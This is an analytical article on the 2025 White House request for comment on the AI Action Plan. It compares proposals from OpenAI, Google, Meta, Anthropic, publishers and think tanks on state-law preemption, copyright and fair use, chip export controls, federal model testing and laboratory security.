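# The 2025 White House request for comment on the AI Action Plan and the proposals it received

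## What the White House asked for and how the request worked

On 6 February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, asked the public what the government's new AI Action Plan should contain. It used a request for information (RFI), a notice in which a US agency asks for ideas without proposing a rule. Companies, trade associations, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and many private individuals replied. OSTP published 10,068 of their responses, or filings, on 24 April, and the White House published the Plan on 23 July. Because everyone answered the same notice in the same few weeks, readers can use the filings to compare fairly directly what OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and their critics wanted from the federal government.

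### The orders behind the request

The request followed a change of president. In October 2023, Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which set out eight principles for AI policy, beginning with safety and security, and gave federal agencies a long list of tasks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find an AI system's flaws. Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The law firm Covington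 observed in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the reporting and red-teaming requirements might not apply to most AI systems.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled many of his predecessor's orders at once. Trump's report to Congress, *House Document 119-28* (2025), attributes the revocation to that order. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which deals only with AI. Commentators sometimes confuse the two. *AI in every home*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), says Executive Order 14179 revoked Biden's order on Trump's first day.

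In the new order, Trump told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to submit a plan for achieving that policy. The order's list of officials and agencies they were to work with does not include the public. OSTP later said the order had directed the request for comment, but the order requires only the plan, so consulting the public seems to have been OSTP's own choice.

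### The notice of 6 February

The Federal Register published the notice, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), under the heading of the National Science Foundation. The coordination office for Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research, issued it on behalf of OSTP. Some respondents therefore addressed their letters to the science foundation and others to NITRD, though the audience for both was the White House.

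The rules were short. Responses were due by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 15 March. Each person or institution could send one, of no more than 15 pages in type of at least 12 points, and had to give a name. OSTP asked for "the highest priority policy actions" and encouraged concrete proposals, but it put no specific questions. Instead it listed 19 topics that a respondent might address:

- on the physical side, chips, data centres and energy;
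- on the technology, model development, open source, explainability, cybersecurity, data privacy, and technical and safety standards;
- on government and the economy, regulation, procurement, defence, research, education and the workforce, competition, intellectual property, uses of AI, international collaboration and export controls.

The list was so broad that respondents could write about nearly anything. A 15-page limit still forced large organisations to choose what to include, so what a company left out of its filing can also be informative, though only weakly.

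All respondents also had to include a fixed statement in which they approved public release, declared that the document contained no confidential business information, and agreed that the government could reuse its contents in the Plan "without attribution". The Center for Democracy & Technology, or CDT (2025), a digital rights nonprofit, printed the statement at the top of its filing.

Before inviting suggestions, OSTP said the Plan would define actions to enhance "America's AI dominance" and ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private innovation. The language of dominance came from Trump's order, but where Trump had written more loosely of "barriers to American AI innovation", OSTP identified the barrier as government demands on companies. OSTP also told respondents that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate", a strong claim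 about an order that had lasted less than 15 months and whose reporting duties reached few models. In the White House's launch statement, *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), OSTP's principal deputy director, Lynne Parker, called the Plan a first step in "securing and advancing American AI dominance".

This framing made it easier to argue for fewer rules than for new ones. Respondents who wanted fewer rules could cite the notice itself, while those who wanted a new rule had to argue that the burden was necessary or that the rule would help the United States stay ahead. The wording of the replies partly reflects this. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* reports OpenAI's warning that state laws risk "undermining America's leadership position", and the defense by Hollywood figures, on the other side of the copyright dispute,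 of protections that "have helped America flourish".

It is much harder to tell whether the framing changed what people asked for or only how they presented it. The list of topics included both regulation and safety standards. Many individuals also ignored the framing. The newsletter Transformer, in *I summarised the AI Action Plan comments for you*, found overwhelmingly negative views of AI among the general public's responses.

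### What OSTP owed the people who wrote in

The White House had very few obligations to the people who commented, and this difference from ordinary rulemaking affects what one can conclude from the filings. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires a federal agency to go through "notice and comment" before it issues a binding regulation. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, a Congressional Research Service report, sets out the steps. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments for typically at least 30 days, and reviews them. It then publishes the final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and its responses to the comments.

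The Act's text requires only that agencies consider the comments they receive. Judges added the duty to reply, at first by treating a rule as arbitrary if the agency had left important objections unanswered, as the legal scholar Ronald Levin explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (2025). In 2015 the Supreme Court called the duty procedural, writing that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". A comment in a rulemaking is thus a kind of legal document, as Susan Dudley of George Washington University puts it in *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process* (2021). The final rule has to rest on the public record, and a court that later reviews the rule may weigh a commenter's evidence even if the agency ignored it.

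Notice-and-comment requirements did not apply to the AI Action Plan. The Congressional Research Service notes that general statements of policy are exempt, and the Plan is an advisory document without the force of law. The glossary in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Congressional and Regulatory Correspondence* describes requests for information as a way to get input on carrying out a law, or on whether a rule is needed. OSTP promised only to take comments "into consideration". It did not have to answer them, summarise them or give reasons for rejecting them.

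A match between a company's filing and the Plan is evidence of agreement, but on its own it is poor evidence of influence. Officials may have taken the idea from that filing, from another that proposed the same thing, or from a private meeting. They may also have intended the measure all along, since Trump had fixed the policy two weeks before anyone could comment. For a regulation, a reader could check the agency's published responses to see what it made of the company's argument. The Plan has no such official account, and the permission to reuse text without attribution makes a measure's source even harder to trace.

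The filings may still have had as much effect as rulemaking comments. Dudley thinks early informal contact may shape a regulation more than later comments, which arrive after an agency has built a case for its approach. A request for information reaches officials at that early stage. Rulemaking doesn't guarantee an equal hearing either. Levin cites Jonathan Weinberg's finding that officials pay closest attention to industry and other experienced participants, even when the law requires them to consider everyone. The main difference is that in rulemaking, agencies put their reasons in writing.

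### The timetable and the two totals

| Date in 2025 | Days from the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | −3 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 23 January | 0 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 |
| 6 February | 14 | The request appears in the Federal Register |
| 15 March | 51 | The comment period closes |
| 24 April | 91 | OSTP releases 10,068 responses |
| 23 July | 181 | The White House publishes the Plan |

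The public had 37 days to respond. When the White House announced the release of the comments in April, it described a "seven-week span", which is accurate only when counted from the signing of the order. Officials had just over four months after the deadline before the Plan was released, and the public could read the complete set of filings for the last three of those months.

Early reports gave a smaller total than the official 10,068. The law firm Mintz published *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025) before the comments were public, without saying where the number came from. It probably came from a counter on the Federal Register's website, where IAPP saw a count of more than 8,700 on 18 March. NITRD reached the official figure after removing duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request, so the number received must have been higher still.

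Neither NITRD nor the White House explained the gap when they released the responses. The most likely reason is that people used different channels, and a web counter would have missed comments sent by email or post. The notice gave only an email and a postal address, but the launch statement invited comments online. The National Education Association, a teachers' union, marked its filing, *National Science Foundation's Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), as sent through the government site Regulations.gov.

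On 29 April, NITRD opened another request for comment, on a strategic plan for federal AI research. It said in *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it would also consider the Action Plan filings when developing that plan.

### What the filings take for granted

Most organisations wrote for officials who already knew the disputes of early 2025, so they explained little. Several of those disputes concerned China. On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models of the time. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it. The company's low reported costs unsettled investors who had assumed that leadership in AI required enormous spending. Some respondents took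 R1 as evidence that American restrictions on China were failing, while others thought it showed that the restrictions needed tightening.

The main restrictions were export controls, which either require a licence to sell listed goods or technology to certain countries or forbid the sale. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip controls to most of the world and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could obtain advanced AI chips with few limits. Most other countries faced caps on how many they could import. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could not buy them. Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May, so when respondents wrote in March, the new administration could still drop it before then.

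Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed the H20 for China so that its computing power fell within the export limits then in force, but its fast memory made it useful for running trained models. Respondents who wanted stricter controls asked the government to close this gap in the controls. In April, Transformer relayed reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered a million H20s between them to stockpile before new controls arrived.

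Trump's order to review everything done under Biden's order also put the survival of the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in doubt. The Biden administration had set up the institute within NIST to test AI models by agreement with their developers, and agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let NIST examine major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover every company building frontier models, the most capable of their time. Because the institute's survival was in doubt, a respondent who praised its work was also asking the administration to keep it. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

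The executive branch could act on all these matters by itself, but it had much less power over state law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. The industry remained concerned after the veto. By March 2025 state legislators had introduced nearly 800 AI bills that year, according to a tracker that many respondents cited, although IAPP points out that not all of them would have placed requirements on private companies.

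Many companies therefore asked for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. An action plan cannot preempt state law, because preemption requires a statute from Congress or a regulation that an agency issues under authority from Congress. In practice, then, these companies were asking the White House to press Congress to legislate.

Copyright posed a similar difficulty because the White House could take a side in the Plan, but its view would not bind the courts. AI companies train their models on large amounts of text and images, much of it under copyright, and they defend the practice as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without permission. Judges decide fair use case by case, considering the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. When the comment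 period closed, writers, artists and news publishers were already suing AI companies over training, and the US Copyright Office was preparing a report on the question.

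## OpenAI, Google and Meta on state laws, copyright and competition with China

OpenAI, Google and Meta asked the White House for help with state laws and copyright, but gave different reasons. OpenAI argued that American rules were helping China. Meta made a similar argument, mostly to protect its practice of releasing model weights. Google wrote more about cost and practicality, and named China only in a passage on patents.

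### How OpenAI linked American rules to Chinese gains

OpenAI filed its response on 13 March, using all 15 pages the notice allowed. In the opening letter, its vice president for global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), wrote that the Chinese Communist Party meant to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, and that DeepSeek's R1 showed the American lead was "not wide" and was narrowing.

OpenAI then listed four advantages it believed China had. As an authoritarian state, China could marshal data, energy, talent and money quickly. It could also press countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme to adopt Chinese AI. The other two were gains from differences between China's rules and those of democracies, which OpenAI called "regulatory arbitrage" and "copyright arbitrage". American states could enforce AI laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the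 laws would mainly burden the Americans. Chinese developers were unlikely to respect Western copyright and probably already had all the same data, so limits on training would handicap American labs and do little for authors.

OpenAI concluded from this that lifting the limits would protect "freedom of intelligence", which it defined as the freedom to use and benefit from advanced AI, safe from autocratic powers and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy". By defining the phrase so that state legislatures and authoritarian governments both threaten freedom, OpenAI assumed much of what it needed to show.

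OpenAI had reasonable evidence that the US lead was narrow. It described R1 as "at best on par with several US models", which meant a Chinese company was already close to the front. Chinese developers have stayed close since. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) puts their mostly open models at 90% of the capabilities of an American model, at a lower price.

The step about state laws has much less support. Lehane named no law that had slowed an American lab and gave no estimate of compliance costs, writing only that such laws "could" impose burdens and "may" weaken training data. The point about enforcement is plausible, especially for a Chinese model that anyone can download. But China gains from it only if compliance noticeably slows American research or sales, which OpenAI assumed it would.

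### Voluntary testing in exchange for relief from the states

OpenAI proposed that AI companies cooperate with a single federal office under the Commerce Department in return for an easier route to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on frontier model security. The government might create the office by "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". The office would test models on secure federal premises, check foreign models for back doors, coordinate standards for guarding frontier models against national security risks, and share classified intelligence about threats.

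Lehane argued for preemption by citing "781 and counting" AI bills in the states that year. That figure overstates the problem OpenAI offered to solve, because it covers bills on AI in general, while the detailed proposal would preempt only rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's one example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The White House could set up the testing office by itself, but it could not give the companies the preemption they were to get in return.

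The terms also favored developers. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could escape duties like those in SB 1047 by agreeing to cooperate. OpenAI described participation as "purely voluntary" and did not set out what a company would have to show in a test or what would happen if a model did badly. There is still a good case for federal testing, because no state government has the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. But that case doesn't depend on preempting state laws, and Google made it separately.

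### Exports, power and government contracts

OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule but change which countries belonged in them. It would open the top tier, then reserved for close allies, to any country that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed little risk of passing chips on. It would also abolish the per-country caps on computing power. Only countries with a record of letting controlled chips leak to China would stay in the middle tier, and they could move up. China and its few allies would remain barred.

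The reasoning was openly commercial. Lehane described the world outside China's bloc as a "Total Addressable Market" and wanted as many countries as possible to build on American systems before Chinese companies reached them. OpenAI also suggested tightening the existing rules on China by extending the controls to advanced chips for large-scale inference, meaning the running of trained models. That description fits Nvidia's H20, which OpenAI did not name.

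OpenAI wanted lighter regulation and much more government involvement in financing and building infrastructure. It supported a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, loans, and federal commitments to buy computing power. It proposed a National Transmission Highway Act to speed up power lines, fibre and gas pipelines, noting that a transmission line can take ten years or more. It also wanted "AI Economic Zones" where projects might skip some environmental review. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their models. OpenAI asked the government to use the same law to give data centres priority for gas turbines and transformers. It accepted one new duty for AI companies, to supply computing power to public universities.

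OpenAI had a direct stake in federal AI policy. Two months earlier, Trump had announced that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank would invest up to $500 billion in the Stargate data-centre programme, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Argues US Will Forfeit AI Lead to China if It Can’t*.

On procurement, OpenAI complained that federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial sector, and asked for a faster path for AI tools. Its suggested criteria for that path included being incorporated in the United States and having its own model in the top 20 of a recognised benchmark, which would favour OpenAI and exclude most small suppliers. It also asked for quicker security clearances for frontier labs and for federal money to build custom models trained on classified data.

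### Would copyright have lost the race?

OpenAI's legal argument on copyright was that its models learn patterns from works and do not reproduce them for the public, so training creates something new without eroding the value of the originals. Its strategic argument caused most of the anger. Lehane wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American companies are left without fair use.

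The requests that followed were milder than that sentence. OpenAI asked the government to resist foreign copyright rules, assess how much data American firms could get, open up more government data, and weigh in on lawsuits where "pro-innovation principles" were at risk. It did not ask Congress for a new law. It complained that the United States does not clearly protect AI training by statute, but it also credited fair use for the country's many AI startups. In 2023 it had told the US Copyright Office that legislative changes "would be premature", a remark that the trade group Copyright Alliance quoted against it in *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action* (2025).

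The prediction of defeat is the weakest part of OpenAI's filing. OpenAI itself says Chinese labs probably have the data already, and no American ruling would take it from them. The effect of a ruling would therefore depend on how much American labs lost, and that depends on whether they could pay for data they could no longer use for free. OpenAI was already paying for some through content deals with News Corp and Vox Media, while the New York Times was suing it. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* was open to some fair use arguments but called it "absurd" to suggest that the United States would immediately lose if it had to license data.

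OpenAI's own account of AI progress also counts against the claim. Elsewhere in the filing, Lehane wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, halving the resources would undo only the gain from the last doubling, and a lab that lost half its data would be weaker but still able to compete. The rule is rough and lumps data together with computing power, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if a lab lost nearly all its good text or had to destroy a finished model.

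### The reply from publishers and Hollywood

The News/Media Alliance, a group of more than 2,200 American publishers, objected in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that the China argument "wrongly suggests that American AI cannot compete without violating our laws". It considered existing law sufficient and wanted the courts to apply it. It cited a February 2025 ruling in which a district court rejected a fair use defence for AI training aimed at a directly competing product, and more than 100 publicly reported licensing deals between AI companies and rights holders. The deals are good evidence that licensing can work, but they don't show that a lab could license everything it now uses.

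In a footnote, News/Media Alliance noted that OpenAI had suggested DeepSeek may have built its models by distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI, too, was complaining that a competitor had used its work without permission. Its complaint differed legally because it rested on OpenAI's terms of service, but the publishers' point about consistency is fair. By July 2026, according to Brookings, American AI companies were asking Washington to regulate Chinese distillation.

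More than 400 actors, musicians, directors and executives sent a letter just before the deadline, according to TheWrap's *Ben Stiller, Aubrey Plaza Among More Than 400 Stars Who Urge Trump*. The signatories included Paul McCartney, Cate Blanchett, Guillermo del Toro and several employees of Moonvalley AI, an AI company. The letter, which the organisers posted as *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*, rejects the security argument, saying that access to films, writing and music "is not a matter of national security". The signatories wanted AI companies to negotiate licences "just as every other industry does". They counted 2.3 million American jobs in arts and entertainment, with $229 billion in annual wages. These figures don't show how much of the industry AI training would put at risk.

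The signatories accused OpenAI and Google of seeking "a special government exemption". This was somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which had asked the government to defend a doctrine already in force. The accusation fits Meta better, but the signatories did not mention it.

Writers did not all take the same side. Authors Alliance (2025) defended fair use as the part of copyright law that had allowed video recorders, search engines and mass digitisation. OpenAI and the publishers were opponents, but both disliked the European "opt-out", under which developers may copy a work unless its owner objects. OpenAI feared losing data, while the publishers thought that owners could not police the system and would lose their rights by default.

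### The national-security case, and what Chinese practice can justify

*Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, made the security argument more carefully than OpenAI had. The danger it described was what courts could order if developers lost their copyright cases. Plaintiffs in 39 open cases wanted damages, and some wanted courts to order models destroyed or retrained. Damages run from $750 to $30,000 per infringement, and up to $150,000 if it is wilful, so a million infringements could cost from $750 million to $150 billion. The US military already adapts models from Meta and OpenAI, and would lose access to the best ones if their makers went bankrupt.

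The author also explained that China tightly regulates models for public use but exempts those meant for enterprise, education and research from its data and content restrictions, including copyright limits. If American law stayed uncertain, developers might move their training to Japan or Singapore, which have made exceptions for it. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore asked Congress to declare all AI training fair use rather than wait years for the courts.

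This argument is better because it identifies a way copyright could suddenly and seriously damage American AI. But the remedy is broader than the problem requires, since if the danger is ruinous damages, Congress could cap them, or forbid courts from ordering models destroyed, and still make developers pay for what they use. The Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group backed by large technology companies, later asked for something closer to this. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) reports that in October the group wanted the government to oppose "heavily compounded" damages and large classes of plaintiffs, as well as to support fair use.

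Congress could reasonably consider Chinese practice when judging how much a strict American rule would disadvantage the country, but that practice does not settle who should pay for copyrighted text. Such text may have strategic value, but so do chips and electricity, and nobody expects their suppliers to give them away. News/Media Alliance made this comparison with cloud providers. A government that considered the data vital could subsidise licences. Competition with China also has no obvious place among the factors judges weigh in a fair use case.

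In June 2025, two judges ruled on generative AI and fair use under existing law. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Anthropic and Meta Decisions on Fair Use* (2025) describes both decisions. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that training on copyrighted works was fair use but that storing pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the court also found fair use but strongly suggested that better evidence from the plaintiffs might have changed the result. In at least these two cases, American companies had not been "left without fair use access".

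### Google on data, liability and cloud exports

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), also dated 13 March, is a more conventional lobbying document. Google defended fair use and "text-and-data mining exceptions", arguing that they spare developers "unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations" with data owners. It also said that training did not significantly affect rights holders, but gave no evidence. The publishers' licensing deals suggest that at least some owners have income to lose.

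Google saw copyright, privacy and patent law as obstacles to training. It wanted a federal privacy law with exemptions for publicly available information. It also wanted to preserve a procedure that lets companies ask the Patent Office to re-examine patents it has granted. Google warned that foreign holders of bad patents could block American AI, and cited an error rate of nearly 40% in software-related patents from a 2013 study.

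Google asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. Unlike OpenAI, it did not offer testing in exchange. It separately asked the Commerce Department to develop voluntary evaluations for major risks, and proposed "home government" testing, in which other countries would accept the results of tests done in a developer's own country. Google would then not have to repeat similar tests in every market.

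Google's position on liability was the most contentious part of its filing. Google proposed that whoever has most control over a step in an AI system's life should be responsible for that step. It added, "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users." Platformer objected that this would excuse Google if someone used a future Gemini model to create a new pathogen. The second rule does not follow from the first, because a developer chooses the training data and safeguards even though it has little control over what a customer types. Under Google's own principle, the developer should therefore be responsible for a model that readily explains how to make a weapon.

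Google called a possible lack of new energy supply "the core constraint" on AI infrastructure in the near term, and cited a projection that data centres' power demand for AI would grow by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. It asked for faster permits, more transmission lines and better use of the existing grid. Google, itself a cloud provider, also criticised the Diffusion Rule for placing "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", and promised a detailed analysis by May. EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025) reports that Microsoft, a competing provider, had said in January that it was "confident" it could "comply fully" with the rule. The burden may therefore have been lighter than Google implied, or at least uneven.

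### Meta on open models, and where the companies parted

Meta spent most of its filing on the freedom to release model weights, according to Platformer, which obtained a copy from the company. Meta warned that export controls on open models would stop the United States from competing and let companies like DeepSeek "set the AI standard on which the world builds". PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* adds that Meta wanted federal agencies to use open models wherever possible and complained about the cost of differing state rules.

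R1's rapid spread gives some support to Meta's point about standards, but open release also helps rivals. Platformer noted that Meta had left out the awkward fact that researchers had used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.

Meta went furthest on copyright. It asked Trump to act alone, through an executive order, and wanted the administration to call training on publicly available data "unequivocally fair use" (quoted in Creative Collaboration's *Trump sides with Big Tech in AI copyright debate*, 2025). Such an order could direct government lawyers to argue for fair use, but it would not bind judges.

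| | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Preempt rules on frontier model security for companies that join a voluntary federal programme | Preempt laws affecting frontier models and pass one national privacy law | Avoid a patchwork of differing state rules |
| Copyright | Support fair use in lawsuits and abroad | Preserve fair use and data-mining exceptions | Declare training on public data fair use by executive order |
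| Exports | Keep three tiers, admit more countries to the top one, tighten chip controls on China | Reduce the burden on American cloud providers | Impose no export controls on open models |

The companies differed most on export controls, which affect their businesses differently. Google, which sells cloud computing abroad, objected to rules on who may have chips, while Meta, which gives its models away, objected to rules on who may have model weights. OpenAI, which then sold access to closed models, called the choice between open and closed AI a false one. It did not rule out controls on weights, provided that they did not make American models less competitive with Chinese ones.

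## Anthropic, think tanks and safety groups on testing, chips, security and energy

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a week before OpenAI and Google. Anthropic (2025) asked the government to test AI models, keep advanced chips from China, help guard laboratories against theft and expand the electricity supply. It did not request preemption of state AI laws or mention copyright, the two issues on which OpenAI and Google argued hardest, although authors were already suing Anthropic over training. Several think tanks and safety groups wrote about the same problems as Anthropic, and some wanted the government to have powers that no company had proposed.

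### The forecast behind Anthropic's requests

Anthropic based its filing, dated 6 March, on a forecast that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It defined such a system by four properties:

- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering;
- the ability to use every interface open to a person doing digital work, from text and video to a mouse, a keyboard and the internet;
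- the ability to reason through complex tasks alone for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a very capable employee would;
- the ability to act in the physical world by controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic's confidence varied between passages. The phrase "could emerge" is cautious, but Anthropic wrote in the introduction that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", and in a summary for the public it expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027". As evidence, the filing cites "current research trajectories" and an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it includes no calculation that an official could check.

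As of December 2026, the forecast looks plausible but has not yet been fulfilled. Its range runs to the end of 2027, so only the earliest date has arrived. To fulfill it, a system would need all four properties at once, so excelling in one discipline, such as mathematics, would not be enough.

The short timetable helps explain what Anthropic asked for. The executive branch could begin most of it without waiting for Congress.

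### Testing now, and a duty to test only on evidence

Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on its voluntary agreements with developers. It proposed that NIST work with the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department to design national-security tests for powerful models. It said the government would also need staff who understood both AI and weapons, and classified computing facilities to run the tests.

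Anthropic supported this with results from its own testing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released in February, showed "concerning improvements" in supporting parts of biological weapons development. The company found this in internal tests and confirmed it in exercises with the American and British institutes. It also tested DeepSeek's R1, which answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the wording was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be dangerous. It worried about a later model that would answer just as readily, with much more knowledge, and that anyone could download before the US government had examined it.

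Anthropic would make testing compulsory only if evidence emerged that AI systems posed critical national-security risks, and the government would first need the ability to gather that evidence. This order is reasonable but slow by Anthropic's own timeline, which would give officials about two years to hire testers, find the evidence and obtain a legal mandate. Anthropic also didn't say how much evidence would be enough, even though it had just reported a worrying trend in its own model.

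Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not ask for relief from state law in return for cooperating. Brakel (2025), policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, still criticized its lobbying. Brakel's *The White House AI Action Plan* accuses companies including Anthropic, DeepMind and Microsoft of distracting officials with minor issues, presenting regulation as surrender to China and pushing for preemption. The preemption charge does not fit Anthropic's filing.

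### Why Anthropic wanted to control the H20

Anthropic's most specific proposals concerned chips. Nvidia's H20 was worse than its more powerful H100 for the initial training of a model, but it excelled at generating text. This had become important because generating text is much of the computing work in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a problem and developers adjust it to favour the successful ones. With H20s, a Chinese company could do part of the training that the export controls were supposed to hinder.

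Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank that studies innovation policy, explained that text generation depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. It reported that the H20 could read 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and ran trained models about 20% faster. It proposed export controls on any data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory that exceeded 2 terabytes a second. The best Chinese chip reached 1.6, so the limit would have allowed sales only of chips not much better than those China could already make.

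Anthropic's other chip proposals were about smuggling through third countries. Countries at high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. They would promise to align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling to China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

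The AI Diffusion Rule also let a buyer in a middle-tier country order up to about 1,700 H100s without a licence, and the order did not count towards the country's cap. Anthropic estimated that such an order would cost about $40 million. It accepted that legitimate buyers needed some allowance but asked for a lower one, and left the number to the officials who review buyers. The Institute for Progress pointed out that smugglers could set up 60 shell companies and have each order the maximum. That would bring in about 100,000 chips, as many as the largest data centres then under construction would hold.

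Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted tighter controls on China but disagreed about other countries, which OpenAI saw mainly as potential customers. Lehane suggested conditions, including bans on Huawei chips and on serving the Chinese military, but they applied mostly to data centres and their operators. Anthropic wanted commitments from governments and fewer chips sold without review. Its plan would probably reduce smuggling more, while OpenAI's would probably lead to more sales. Which is better depends on whether leaked chips or lost customers would help China more, and neither company tried to measure this.

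### The argument over tighter chip controls

Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes wider use of data and AI, Omaar (2025) argued against relying on chip controls, saying they barely slowed China and hurt American companies. Officials had designed the controls to restrict training, but progress increasingly came from running models, for which H20s and China's stockpile of older A100 chips worked well. Chinese companies could also use domestic chips, while American chipmakers lost access to one of the world's largest markets. Omaar wanted to keep targeted restrictions as "hurdles" but prioritize foreign market share.

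The H20 is poor evidence for this view because the rules did not yet cover it. Anthropic concluded from the same fact that the government should extend the rules to the chip. Omaar also supported some stricter controls, asking the Commerce Department to restrict the parts that Chinese chipmakers still bought abroad, such as memory from South Korea and manufacturing tools from the Netherlands and Japan. Much of the filing is therefore an argument against gaps in the controls, which tighter rules could close. The loss of sales is a separate objection, and stricter controls would increase that loss.

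The Institute for Progress agreed that broad bans weakened American firms in closed markets and, over time, encouraged foreign buyers to design American parts out of their products. It still considered access to chips the largest American advantage over China, and quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said that his company's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips". That remark is hard to reconcile with the claim that the controls barely mattered, although a founder has some reason to blame an embargo.

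The Institute for Progress proposed making the controls conditional. In countries where officials suspected smuggling, each buyer would get a much lower allowance of ordinary chips. Buyers could still order up to 1,700 if the additional chips had features such as geolocation, which reveals where a chip is. This would give chipmakers a commercial reason to build those features. However, the institute also described leading chips as very vulnerable to physical attack, so a smuggler with the chip in hand could try to disable the safeguard.

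In *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, eight researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank, also wanted better chip controls (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025). One of them, Janet Egan, later answered the market-share argument in *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, calling it an "illusion" that sales could trap China inside the American technology ecosystem. The controls also affected friendly countries. In April, CNAS (2025) acknowledged that the Diffusion Rule had caused "substantial concern among international partners" and advised the administration to promote American AI abroad alongside any restrictions.

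Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wanted the United States to coordinate export controls with its allies and rigorously evaluate whether they worked. The request for evaluation was especially useful because both sides relied largely on single examples and predictions about what China would do without American chips.

### Guarding the laboratories and powering them

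Export controls achieve little if someone can steal the finished model. Anthropic pointed out that a thief who copied a frontier model's weights would obtain the product of all the computing power that the United States had tried to deny China. It asked for faster security clearances, new NIST standards for the clusters that train and run models, and channels for laboratories and intelligence agencies to share warnings. It also wanted standards for encryption that protects weights even while a chip is using them. Anthropic proposed encouraging better security through procurement rules rather than a general legal duty.

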